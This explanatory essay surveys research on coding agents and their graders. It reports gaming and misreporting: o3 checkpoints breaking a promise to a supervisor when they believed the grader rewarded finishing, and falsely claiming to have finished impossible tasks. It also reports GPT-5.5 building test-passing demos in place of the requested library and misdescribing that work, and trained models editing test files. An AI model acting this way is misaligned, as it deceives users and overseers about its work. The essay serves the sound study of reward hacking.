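In tabletop games, a player metagames by choosing a move based on knowledge from outside the game, such as a troll's weakness to fire that the player has read in the rulebook but the character doesn't know. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI borrowed the word in a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They use it for a model's reasoning about "feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative of the scenario", whether in training, testing or ordinary use. The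 model doesn't have to be right about the grader, or to have decided whether it is in training. Thinking about grading doesn't count if the task itself describes all of it, so an agent given a test suite to satisfy can think about that suite without metagaming. An agent given only a bug report is metagaming when it wonders which hidden tests will run afterwards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts it more simply, as reasoning in the chain of thought about how the model will be graded or rewarded. (The chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers.)

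Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from one stretch of the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's reasoning model o3. That stretch trained only capabilities and came before any safety training. An automatic monitor marked the chains of thought that contained metagaming. Their share rose over the training, both in alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and on OpenAI's internal sets of hard engineering tasks. On the engineering tasks, the model never wrote that it might be in an alignment test, so that suspicion can't explain the rise there.

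In one environment, the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily during training while the amount of reasoning per sample stayed about the same, so the models were probably not mentioning graders more often just because they reasoned at greater length. Later checkpoints also searched their surroundings more often for a grader they assumed was there.

The clearest figures for coding come from the Impossible Coding Task, which gives an agent a software issue that can't be resolved and checks whether it submits a change while falsely claiming to have finished. Metagaming appeared in 62.1 percent of samples late in capability training, and in 58.3 percent of samples from the o3 that OpenAI deployed after safety training. In one sample, the model wondered whether hidden tests might verify something that the visible ones didn't. An impossible task makes such thoughts more likely, because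 the agent can't pass by writing code that works.

Schoen has commented that even plain requests to fix the bugs in a codebase drew a lot of reasoning about what hidden tests would check and how the grader probably worked, but did not give a rate. Very simple Python problems drew almost none. Schoen's rule of thumb is to imagine a model trained only on tasks scored by outcome, and to ask when thinking about the scoring would have helped it. On an easy problem, the obvious program passes anyway, so guessing about the tests would not have helped.

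OpenAI saw the same increase in metagaming in training runs more recent than o3's. According to the news site Forkast, the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, reports a higher rate of written metagaming than for GPT-5.5.

### Rare in real use, or rarely written down

Confirmed metagaming is very rare in real use. OpenAI sampled ChatGPT traffic and its staff's recent work with Codex, flagged possible cases and had people review them. The reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of the Codex conversations and about 0.03 percent of individual ChatGPT replies.

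These rates don't establish that ChatGPT metagames three times as often as Codex. If the average ChatGPT conversation had 20 replies, a rate of 0.03 percent per reply could mean that up to 0.6 percent of conversations contained some metagaming. The two products also ran different models, and OpenAI warns that the rates aren't comparable between models.

o3's metagaming rate of 58.3 percent comes from a single task that puts the model under pressure. The near-zero rate in public traffic comes from other models doing whatever people asked, much of which would give a model no reason to think about grading. The counting also differed, since a person had to confirm each case from real use. The difference between the two rates is therefore not a fall in metagaming after o3's public release.

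All of these figures are based only on what a model wrote down. In an environment that tests whether a model will falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent of samples at the end of o3's capability training to 2.7 percent at deployment, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The deployed model may have stopped thinking about the grader or only stopped mentioning it, and OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which.

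Models can evidently think about a grader without writing about it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In the paper's own tests, designed to reveal an interest in the grader, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent, so they must have taken some of those actions without mentioning the grader.

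Models can also think about a grader without working for it. Metagaming rose during o3's training, but the rate at which OpenAI saw the model successfully exploit flaws in its training tasks stayed very low. A model might wonder what the hidden tests contain and still write good code.

### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They call this dependence reward-seeking, and a model that aimed to satisfy its grader would show something close to it.

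The simplest way to test this view would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or take it for a trick. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user would prefer. If it did so because it expected the real grader to reward that choice, it was still working for a grader.

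The researchers therefore trained the belief into the model. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where OpenAI's training grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. Another 4,600 documents described users who prefer the longer for-loop. The researchers trained one copy of the model on both sets and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same coding tasks. The documents described only what the grader and users prefer, not how AI models respond, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

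The two parties have to disagree because a model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader wants. This happened in early trials that described a single party's preference. With opposed preferences, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. If the copies use them in 80 and 30 percent of programs, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero.

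Percentage points understate changes near 0 or 100 percent. A rise from 90 to 99 percent is only 9 points, but it multiplies the odds by 11, from 9:1 to 99:1. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore converted each rate p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. For rates of 80 and 30 percent, the difference is 1.386 − (−0.847) ≈ 2.23.

They repeated the procedure with single versus double quotation marks, and with catching exceptions versus letting the program stop with an error. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law.

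To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. But on three other coding evaluations, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but the documents about graders may also have been more persuasive than the others. Such a bias would distort the size of the gap at a single checkpoint much more than the change in the gap from one checkpoint to another, because every checkpoint was given the same documents.

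The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew across four checkpoints from o3's capability training, whichever party the grader was set against. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints weren't just becoming more obedient to anyone the documents described. The growth was pronounced on the short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on 133 programming exercises that the model solved as an agent, the evaluation most like a coding agent's normal work.

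The short Python tasks have no tests. In a typical one, the model writes a function that returns the names of all users with the role "admin", in a single turn and with nothing to run. In a transcript that the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint guessed that the conversation might be part of training, recalled that OpenAI's graders reward single quotation marks, and used them throughout. This is what working for an absent grader would look like. But the model had just been trained on thousands of documents about graders, so the experiment can't show how often a model without that training would assume there is a grader. Using single quotation marks also does the user no harm.

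Højmark and colleagues tried a choice with more at stake. In one coding task the agent can finish only by using a certain file-editing tool, and it gets access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

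| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By late in training, whether the model kept its word depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. These checkpoints had no safety training and came from a single training run, so the rates don't describe any model that people use. Each rate also comes from a single altered copy, although five repeats of an earlier version of the procedure gave results that differed by only 4 to 6 points.

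The experiment also bears on whether training on tests causes this behaviour. Redwood Research had trained versions of two open-weight models on coding tasks with unit tests, and both had learned to pass by editing the test files. After that training, the average gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. A narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain why either model moved towards the grader's preference in loops. Exception-catching followed the same trend, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed habit of catching every exception. However, these models had learned to cheat, and a model trained on sounder tests might have changed less.

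### Reading a task for its author

Critics of the idea of metagaming object that working out who wrote a task, and why, is ordinary comprehension. A prompt doesn't specify what belongs to the scenario. Two authors may write the same words, but one may think the model shouldn't consider the grading, while the other may expect it to think about what a good result would be and how someone might judge it. The model can't tell which author wrote the prompt without reasoning about the author, and that reasoning may already count as metagaming. These critics conclude that the label describes what the researchers hoped the model would think about rather than a property of the model.

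Schoen accepts that the concept needs a better definition, but replies that many cases are clear enough, such as when a model receives a task and starts to reason about monitors or rewards that the task never mentions. Schoen also says that the critics treat the most confusing transcripts as typical, and points out that the original work didn't call metagaming harmful in itself.

The objection does weaken the rates as evidence that models aim to satisfy a grader. A careful programmer who asks "what would a tester try here?" may remember the empty list for the user's sake. Such a thought helps identify the model's aim only when the user's request conflicts with the test the model expects. Suppose a user wants the median function to raise an error on an empty list, and the model suspects that hidden tests expect it to return 0. Whatever the model thinks about the tests, its code will show whether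 it put them or the user's request first.

The objection is weaker against the belief experiment, which is built on conflicts of this kind, but it still has some force. The "users" in the documents are programmers worldwide, not the author of the particular request. A model that takes a request to be a training exercise could reasonably conclude that its author wants whatever the grader rewards, and choose its quotation marks to match. The broken promise is harder to excuse as an attempt to follow someone's wishes, because the supervisor had said in the conversation what the agent must not do. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint also described its own plan as deception before carrying it out.

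### What a model would do for an imagined grader

Almost any code would please some imaginable grader, so the view makes predictions only if evidence other than the code shows which grader the model has in mind. If the model assumes no grader, the view predicts little. Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking model's behaviour then has no anchor, because the approval it seeks is undefined. Such a model might fall back on habit and still do decent work.

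On this view, if a user asks for ten features and supplies no tests, the model should finish the ones it expects to be checked. If it expects a hidden suite with a test for every feature, it will build all ten. If it expects a reviewer who reads the summary and tries the start page, it may leave stubs behind buttons the reviewer is unlikely to press. Telling it that someone will inspect the last four features should shift its effort towards them, even if the request stays the same. The view would also fit a model that delivers more when an oracle is available, but a model aiming at correct code might do the same, because it would use the oracle to find its mistakes.

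The purpose of a self-test would depend on who the model thinks will see it. If the model expects hidden tests, it writes its own to prepare for them, and they should try the inputs it thinks the hidden suite contains. For the median function, that could well include an empty list, which would also be useful to the user. If the model expects a reviewer to judge the tests along with the code, it also writes them to impress the reviewer. It might then write a dozen tests on easy lists and loosen any that fail, so that they all pass. If it expects no credit for tests and no help from them, it should write few.

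On this view, effort should fall when the model believes that nobody will grade the work. Telling the model so in the prompt is a poor test, because steady effort could mean either that the model cares about correct code or that it doesn't believe the prompt. A better test would train the belief into the model, as Højmark and colleagues did with coding style. One copy of the model would learn that a certain kind of request is always graded, another would learn that it never is, and both would then receive the same request of that kind. A habit that depends on the prompt's wording should appear equally in both copies, so if only the copy that expected no grade checked less or left more unfinished, that would suggest the model was working for a grader.

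## How good the code is when no tests are supplied

The three views differ on what an agent leaves unfinished, so it is useful to compare what an agent delivers on the same task with and without tests. Ma and colleagues did this with the data table that their two agents had to rebuild. The agents scored lower without the tests, but some of the highest-scoring work lacked what the agents had been asked to produce.

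### One component, built with and without tests

The table comes from Fluent UI, Microsoft's library of ready-made parts for web pages, and has about 5,800 lines of code. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns by dragging their edges and move between cells with the keyboard. The original works with React, and the new version had to work with Angular, another framework for building web pages. It also had to be a reusable library that other programmers could import into their own pages. The task description required standalone building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos".

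Both agents ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line. One used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each started with no project code and could install whatever it liked from the internet. Ma and colleagues ran each agent three times in each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

- Without the oracle, the agent had to check its own work and decide when it was finished.
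- With the oracle and a cautious prompt, the agent could also run 222 tests as often as it wanted. The prompt called them "a development aid, not as the goal".
- With the oracle and a looser prompt, that warning was gone. The instructions told the agent to read the names of any failed tests, fix the component and run the tests again.

The tests operate the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column header and checking the order of the rows. An agent that ran them saw each test's name and result but not its code. The original React table passes all 222 tests, so they require only behavior that the original already has.

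### Real libraries, but unfinished

Without the oracle, Claude scored 177, 165 and 189 out of 222, and GPT-5.5 scored 148, 166 and 173. The libraries lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. Even so, five of the six included the file that Angular needs to package a library for publication, and all six included unit tests that the agent had written.

Those unit tests checked parts of the code but did not test hovering, clicking or dragging on the table in a browser. In five of the six runs, the agent never mentioned a browser test in its readable reasoning. In the other, Claude considered one but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". That run scored 189, the best of the six, with 33 behaviours missing.

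No time limit forced the agents to stop. Claude finished after 17 to 27 minutes without the oracle and worked for 65 to 221 minutes with it, running the tests 35 to 114 times.

The result slightly favours the habit view. The task asked for a table that looked and behaved like the original in a browser, so opening both and comparing them was an obvious check, and the agents had plenty of time to make it. Instead, they wrote some unit tests, saw them pass and exited, which is closer to what the habit view predicts. A model with a correctness target could still have produced these libraries, since without a failed test it may mistake an unfinished table for a finished one.

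These runs give little support to the view that models work to satisfy a grader even when it is absent. Every agent received a task description saying that "the automated checks verify a subset of this parity", where parity means matching the original in behaviour and appearance. Even the agents without the oracle had therefore read that automated checks existed and roughly what they covered. A model working to satisfy those checks would also have had good reason to try the table in a browser. Nothing in the runs independently supports the reply that the model imagined laxer checks. Because every agent was told about the checks, the runs also can't show how an agent works when it believes that nobody will grade the result.

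### Passing the tests with the wrong code

A browser can't display a library on its own, so to use the oracle, an agent had to build a demo, a small application that puts the table on a page. The tests ran against that demo. An agent could therefore take a shortcut by writing sorting code in the demo instead of importing it from the library, and the tests would still pass.

Ma and colleagues therefore audited the delivered code as well as scoring it. They examined the four table features that have to keep track of something during use, which are row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each feature, they found the relevant code in the library and the demo, and counted the places where the demo called the library. If there were none, the demo had implemented the feature itself. In some of these cases the library contained a full implementation that nothing used,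 and in others it had no implementation.

| Agent and prompt | Scores out of 222 | Parts, out of four, that ran on the demo's own code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, cautious prompt | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, looser prompt | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5, cautious prompt | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5, looser prompt | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

The problem occurred in seven of the 12 runs and affected 20 of the 48 parts. The library had an unused implementation of 12 of those parts and no implementation of the other eight. A programmer who wants to reuse the table would be relying on code that no browser test has exercised where the implementation was unused, and would have a table that can't sort or resize where it was missing. One GPT-5.5 run delivered everything in a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, although its final message reported standalone table parts.

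To confirm the audit, the researchers disabled library code and reran the tests. They replaced the method that sets a column's width with one that does nothing, in a GPT-5.5 run and a Claude run that had both scored 222. All 29 resize tests still passed in the GPT-5.5 run, because the demo was resizing the columns itself, but 12 of the 29 failed in the Claude run. Disabling any of the other 11 unused implementations also changed nothing. As a further control, the researchers disabled keyboard navigation in two runs whose demos did use the library, and 15 of 34 tests failed in one and 7 of 34 in the other.

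These results are evidence against the idea that GPT-5.5, at least, aims for correct code. The request explicitly ruled out this kind of demo, yet GPT-5.5 put tested behaviour in the demo in all five runs where it used the tests. Claude did the same in two of six runs. A model aiming for a working library would have made the demo call it, because otherwise the tests would not check the library.

It is harder to tell which of the other two views the results support. In one run, a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning included a plan to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the software that runs the tests). This sounds as if the model was trying to satisfy the grader. But a trained habit of fixing whatever fails until every test passes would produce the same code, and a model can describe a habit in words that sound like a plan.

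Keyboard navigation stayed in the library in ten of the 11 oracle runs that had a demo, whereas selection moved to the demo in seven. The tests pass in either case, so an aim of passing them can't explain the difference. Ma and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the form of the code mattered. The task specified keyboard navigation as a directive, which in Angular is a piece of behaviour that a programmer attaches to a page element. It specified sorting and selection as services, which are separate objects that the page has to call. If attaching the directive was easy and calling the services took more work than writing a few new lines in the demo, then the model put code wherever was most convenient when the tests made no difference. This would fit both habit and a grader-directed aim that leaves the model indifferent to anything the grader doesn't check.

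The warning in the cautious prompt may have helped Claude, since both of its affected runs used the looser prompt, but six runs are too few to tell. If the prompt made no difference and two of the six runs went wrong, there would still be a one in five chance that both were among the three with the looser prompt.

### The unused oracle and the missing extras

The score of 161 in the table is from a run in which GPT-5.5 had the oracle but never used it. The agent displayed the testing tool's help text once, built a library, reviewed it and exited after about nine minutes. Its score is within the range of the runs without the oracle.

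A routine of building, reviewing and exiting explains why the agent didn't run the tests better than an aim of writing correct code or satisfying the grader does. Either aim would have given it a reason to run them, since they would have taken little effort and shown what was wrong with its table. Ma and colleagues conclude instead that using the oracle, rather than merely having it, leads agents to put behaviour in the demo. This run only weakly supports that, because the agent built no demo and so had nowhere else to put the behaviour.

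Claude's oracle runs also left out things that its other runs included. All three runs without the oracle produced libraries with the packaging file and 10 or 11 files of unit tests. None of the six oracle runs produced either, although four of them built libraries that did all the work the audit looked for. All three runs without the oracle turned on strict type checking, a setting that catches certain mistakes before a program runs, but only one of the six oracle runs did.

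Part of this may be due to the choice of build tool. Without the oracle, Claude always set up its project with Angular's own command-line tool, but with the oracle it used a lighter build tool in five of six runs. Ma and colleagues accept that this choice affected the packaging. A model aiming at correct code could reasonably have thought its own unit tests unnecessary when it had 222 better ones, but it had no such reason to neglect the packaging, since the task called for a production-grade library. The loss is consistent with any explanation in which Claude had come to treat passing the tests as finishing the job.

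### What one task can establish

The study covers one task and two agents, with three runs in each cell. But the gap in scores is too wide to be due to chance, since every run that used the oracle scored at least 221 and no other run scored above 189. It is unknown whether the gap would be as large for a payment system or a command-line program.

The runs also differed in more than access to the tests. The agents with the oracle received the original table's demo pages, which show the component's intended uses, and some of the improvement may have come from seeing them. The looser prompt also changed several instructions at once. Only the agents with the oracle needed a demo that the tests could drive, so the clean audit of the no-oracle runs is little evidence of what those agents would have done with one.

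Ma and colleagues had to write a demo around each of the six libraries to score those runs, and how they wrote it could change the score. An early version of one demo supplied some keyboard navigation that the agent's library lacked, and removing that navigation lowered the score from 170 to 148. After applying the same check to all six, the researchers estimated the remaining error at one to eight behaviours per run, far less than the gap.

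The final score used the same tests that the agents with the oracle had been running. Those 222 tests cover only part of the original's behaviour. An agent that works through the failing tests by name will do well on that part but may do no better on the rest, so the gap in scores probably overstates the gap in quality. A second suite that no agent had seen would give a fairer comparison. For the task's stated purpose, a working library that scores 165 could well be more useful than a demo that scores 222.

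### What maintainers rejected

Browser tests can show that a column sorts, but not whether another programmer would be willing to maintain the sorting code. METR recruited four maintainers who judged something close to that. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The patches came from five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

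The maintainers accepted far fewer of the models' patches than passed the benchmark's hidden tests. On average, their acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automated score. They had also accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. This adjustment reduced the average gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply that the models averaged roughly 58 percent on the automated score and 23 percent with the maintainers, or 33 percent after the adjustment.

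Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. But the human patches were already part of their projects, so maintainers may have recognised some and accepted them for that reason. In that case, 68 percent understates how strict they were, and the true gap is smaller than 24 points. METR also tried a gentler standard, counting any test-passing patch that maintainers considered at least 80 percent of the way to acceptance, and found a similar gap.

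The maintainers rejected patches mainly for failing to fix the issue, breaking other code or having poor code quality, and the proportions varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also rejected more of its patches for failing to fix the issue. Many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed with Claude Opus 4 and had no fault worse than poor style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on style. GPT-5's patches were considerably worse written than those of the Anthropic models.

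METR does not conclude that agents can't satisfy maintainers, because the agents had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches in response to them. METR thinks better prompts could resolve many of the complaints about style. However, METR made the review more lenient by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests, though projects normally require tests. The models are now old, and a single patch can't show whether errors build up when an agent extends its own code over successive requests.

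METR's review doesn't favor any of the three views, because all of them allow for badly written code that works. Tests hardly measure style, so test-based reward would have built few habits of good style. A model aiming to satisfy a test suite would have no use for good style, and a correctness target concerns what the code does, not how it is written. Some patches passed the tests without fixing the issue, but this isn't evidence that the models were aiming at the tests. For the main analysis, METR selected only patches that passed, so any fault the maintainers found had to be one that the tests had missed.

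### Security that the request leaves out

Robust code has to cope with hostile input as well as unusual input. Someone who asks for a login page wants it to resist attackers but rarely says so, and an ordinary test suite may not check for that. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built around this situation, with 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the result with little review.

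Each task starts from a real security flaw that a project's programmers introduced and later fixed. The researchers take the version before the fix and delete the whole feature that contained the flaw. A language model then writes a request for the missing feature, under instructions not to mention security. The agent implements the feature in the full codebase, which averages 236,000 lines. Hidden functional tests check that the feature works, and hidden security tests, taken from the original fix, check that the flaw is absent. The researchers read every security test and rewrote those that would have rejected an equally secure solution with a different design.

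Claude 4 Sonnet, run in a scaffold called SWE-agent, produced working features most often, in 57.0 percent of tasks. Its solution was both working and secure in only 11.8 percent of tasks, so about four in five of its working solutions had a security flaw. Every task was one where human programmers had already made a mistake, so this is not an estimate of how often AI-written code in general is insecure.

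One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites, where the agent had to write the function that checks a password against its stored, scrambled version. The function should always return false for accounts that have no usable password. The agent's version rejected these immediately, skipping the slow calculation that a normal check requires. An attacker who times the responses can use the difference to work out which usernames exist. The secure version runs a dummy calculation so that every check takes about the same time. Both versions would pass any test that looks only at what the function returns.

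Zhao and colleagues then told the agent which type of weakness the task involved, and the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8 to 15.1 percent (from 22 tasks to 28). When the agent instead had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list before starting, that share was 14.5 percent, but the share of solutions that worked, whether secure or not, fell from 57.0 to 50.0 percent.

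Most of the security failures probably came from a lack of skill, or at least from an inability to turn a general warning into the right lines of code. If the model could have written secure code and produced insecure code only because no one had asked for security, a direct warning should have helped a great deal, but it helped only a little. The failures also grew more common as the tasks became harder. Of the agent's working solutions, 20 of 87 were secure when the reference solution changed one file, compared with two of 19 when it changed more than one. A model with a correctness target would show this pattern, but so would any model of limited ability.

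Newer models do much better. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI-written code, runs current agents on an extended version of the benchmark. Its latest figures appear in Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, published in September:

| Model and agent | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
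| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |

Even with the strongest of these models, more than half of the working solutions still contained the flaw. Models that produce working code equally often can also differ in how often that code is secure. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a leaderboard of earlier runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both produced working solutions in 84.9 percent of tasks when used in the coding tool Cursor. GPT-5.5's solutions were also secure in 24.0 percent of tasks, and Claude's in 11.2 percent.

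The scores depend on how Endor Labs treats memorised answers. The original fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training, and the company discounts any solution it judges that the agent remembered or looked up. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that this lowered Opus 5's security score from 46.4 to 32.4 percent. A language model makes the final decision in each suspicious case, and it may sometimes be wrong. The scores also change between editions. In July, *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (Compagna, 2026) reported 70.9 percent for function and 23.5 percent for security for that model, several points above the September figures. Differences of two or three points between agents therefore mean little.

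In some solutions, a model inferred a security need that the request never stated. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, keeps an error log that can contain private information, and one task asked for a way to read it over the network. The flawed version served the log as an ordinary file that anyone on the network could open. Before editing anything, Fable 5.1 read the code that serves such files and noticed that they bypass the login check. It then wrote a page that requires a login. According to Compagna, the agent had not looked up the original fix, and its code differed from that fix in several ways.

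The model inferred what the feature needed from the surrounding code, with no security test to run, which is how a model with a correctness target should behave. But the company chose to publicise this success, and the prompt did mention security. Endor Labs tells every agent to follow good security practice, and Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt also contained a light general reminder. A model could have behaved the same way because it responds to such a line out of habit, or because the line suggests that someone will check. Running the same tasks with and without the line would show how much it contributed to the model's care.

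## Whether models write tests without being asked

An agent can write its own tests when its task has none. Some models do this far more often than others, even with the same tasks and instructions.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 5,000 recorded runs on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Six models attempted every issue with a standard prompt, and four of them attempted every issue again with a changed prompt. All the runs used mini-SWE-agent, a light scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line. It has no special tools for testing, so the model decides whether and when to write tests and what to put in them.

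The test writing was partly prompted, because the standard prompt recommends testing edge cases to make sure the fix is robust. The agents could also run each project's existing tests, but not the hidden tests used to score their patches.

| Model | Issues with a new test file | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |
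| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |

The three models that most often wrote test files resolved the fewest issues, but the models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the tests did harm. Comparing the issues each model resolved with those it didn't is more informative. Claude wrote test files for 85 percent of the issues it resolved and 80 percent of those it didn't, and Kimi for about 98 percent of both. DeepSeek had the largest gap, at 92 and 83 percent. Even this gap is weak evidence that writing tests helped, because a run that goes wrong early may never get as far as writing a test.

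The figure for GPT-5.2 measures only how often it created test files, and an agent can check its work without creating one. It can call the function it has just fixed from the command line and read the answer, or run the project's existing tests. Chen and colleagues counted neither. They counted only new files named in the usual way for Python tests, such as those beginning with "test_", so they would have missed a scratch file called check.py. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages, uses a broader measure. It records the strongest check the agent ran at the end, which may be a relevant test, a manual check, a build or nothing.

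### What the test files contained

Unit tests usually check a result with an assertion, a statement that raises an error if a condition is false. The agents' files contained far more statements that only print a value. Applied to the faulty median function that discards repeated values, the two kinds look like this:

```
print(median([5, 5, 5, 1, 2]))
assert median([5, 5, 5, 1, 2]) == 5
```

The first line displays 2 and raises no error, so the agent discovers the fault only if it reads the output and realises that the answer should be 5. The second line raises an error, but to write it, the agent has to commit to an expected answer.

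Across the five models that regularly wrote test files, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 print statements that reveal a value and 8,796 assertions, or about five prints per assertion. The ratio was about three to one for Gemini and more than six to one for Kimi. At least 70 percent of each model's prints displayed a concrete value, such as a function's result. Most of the others reported an error or whether an operation had succeeded.

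This count may understate how much the agents were checking. The researchers left out prints of fixed text, such as a line reading "Expected: 3". If a file printed that line and then the actual result, they counted one print and no assertion, even though the agent could compare the two values by reading them. Such a file can work for an agent that reads its output carefully, but it is a poor permanent test because programmers won't read the printed output every time they run thousands of tests.

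More than half of each model's assertions required an exact value. Only 3.5 to 9.2 percent accepted a range or an approximate value, or checked that the program raised a particular exception. A test that the median function rejects an empty list would belong in that group, so the agents wrote few formal checks of this kind of robustness.

On average, the agents wrote the first of these files about two-fifths of the way through a run and the last about four-fifths through. This suggests that they used the files partly to understand the program while they repaired it, and not just for a final check.

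Lack of skill is unlikely to explain why models print so much. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compares tests by agents and humans using a mutation score, the share of small deliberate faults in a program that its tests detect. Claude's tests scored 75 percent, the human tests 57 percent and Codex's 55 percent, though Codex averaged only 58 tests against 752 for the humans. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that when a task asks for tests, better models write fewer and more precise ones. The number of tests a model writes is therefore a poor guide to how well it tests.

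### Telling models to write tests, or not to

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt, telling GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file that runs. For Kimi and DeepSeek, they removed the standard advice about testing and told the models not to create new test files or scripts.

| Model | Instruction | Issues with a new test file | Issues resolved | Gained | Lost | Input tokens |
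|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 2.4% → 95.6% | 359 → 359 | 27 | 27 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 62.0% → 97.8% | 371 → 366 | 17 | 22 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | no new tests | 97.6% → 30.2% | 317 → 304 | 43 | 56 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | no new tests | 88.4% → 14.6% | 300 → 291 | 48 | 57 | −32.9% |

When the prompt asked for tests, GPT-5.2 wrote test files on almost every issue but resolved the same number of issues as before, with 27 new successes offset by 27 new failures. Each model attempted each issue only once per prompt, and results can vary between attempts even with an identical prompt, so it is unknown how many of those 54 outcomes would have changed without the request for tests.

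None of the four differences in issues resolved is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that test files make no difference. With the new prompt, Kimi resolved 43 issues it had failed with the old one and failed 56 it had resolved. If the prompt had no effect, each of these 99 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 23 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in Kimi's success rate runs from −6.4 to +1.2 percentage points, so the data are compatible with either a substantial loss or a small gain. If the true loss were the measured 2.6 points, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in four.

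The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of testing. Under the changed prompt, Kimi and DeepSeek could still run the existing tests or check their code directly from the command line, but they weren't allowed to write new scripts of any kind, including ones that only reproduce the bug. The runs with the standard prompt came from public records, and some used a different release of the scaffold. Chen and colleagues therefore don't attribute the differences to the prompt alone.

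The token savings are clearer. Kimi used about half as many input tokens and DeepSeek about two-thirds as many, partly because both models took fewer steps. A scratch test's output also stays in the prompt, adding input tokens to every later step. When GPT-5.2 had to write tests, it used 9 percent more input tokens and 20 percent more output tokens but resolved no more issues.

### Tests in real projects

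In real projects, agents usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers review before merging. The largest recent comparison, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), covers 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Of those pull requests, 18,375 show traces of a coding agent.

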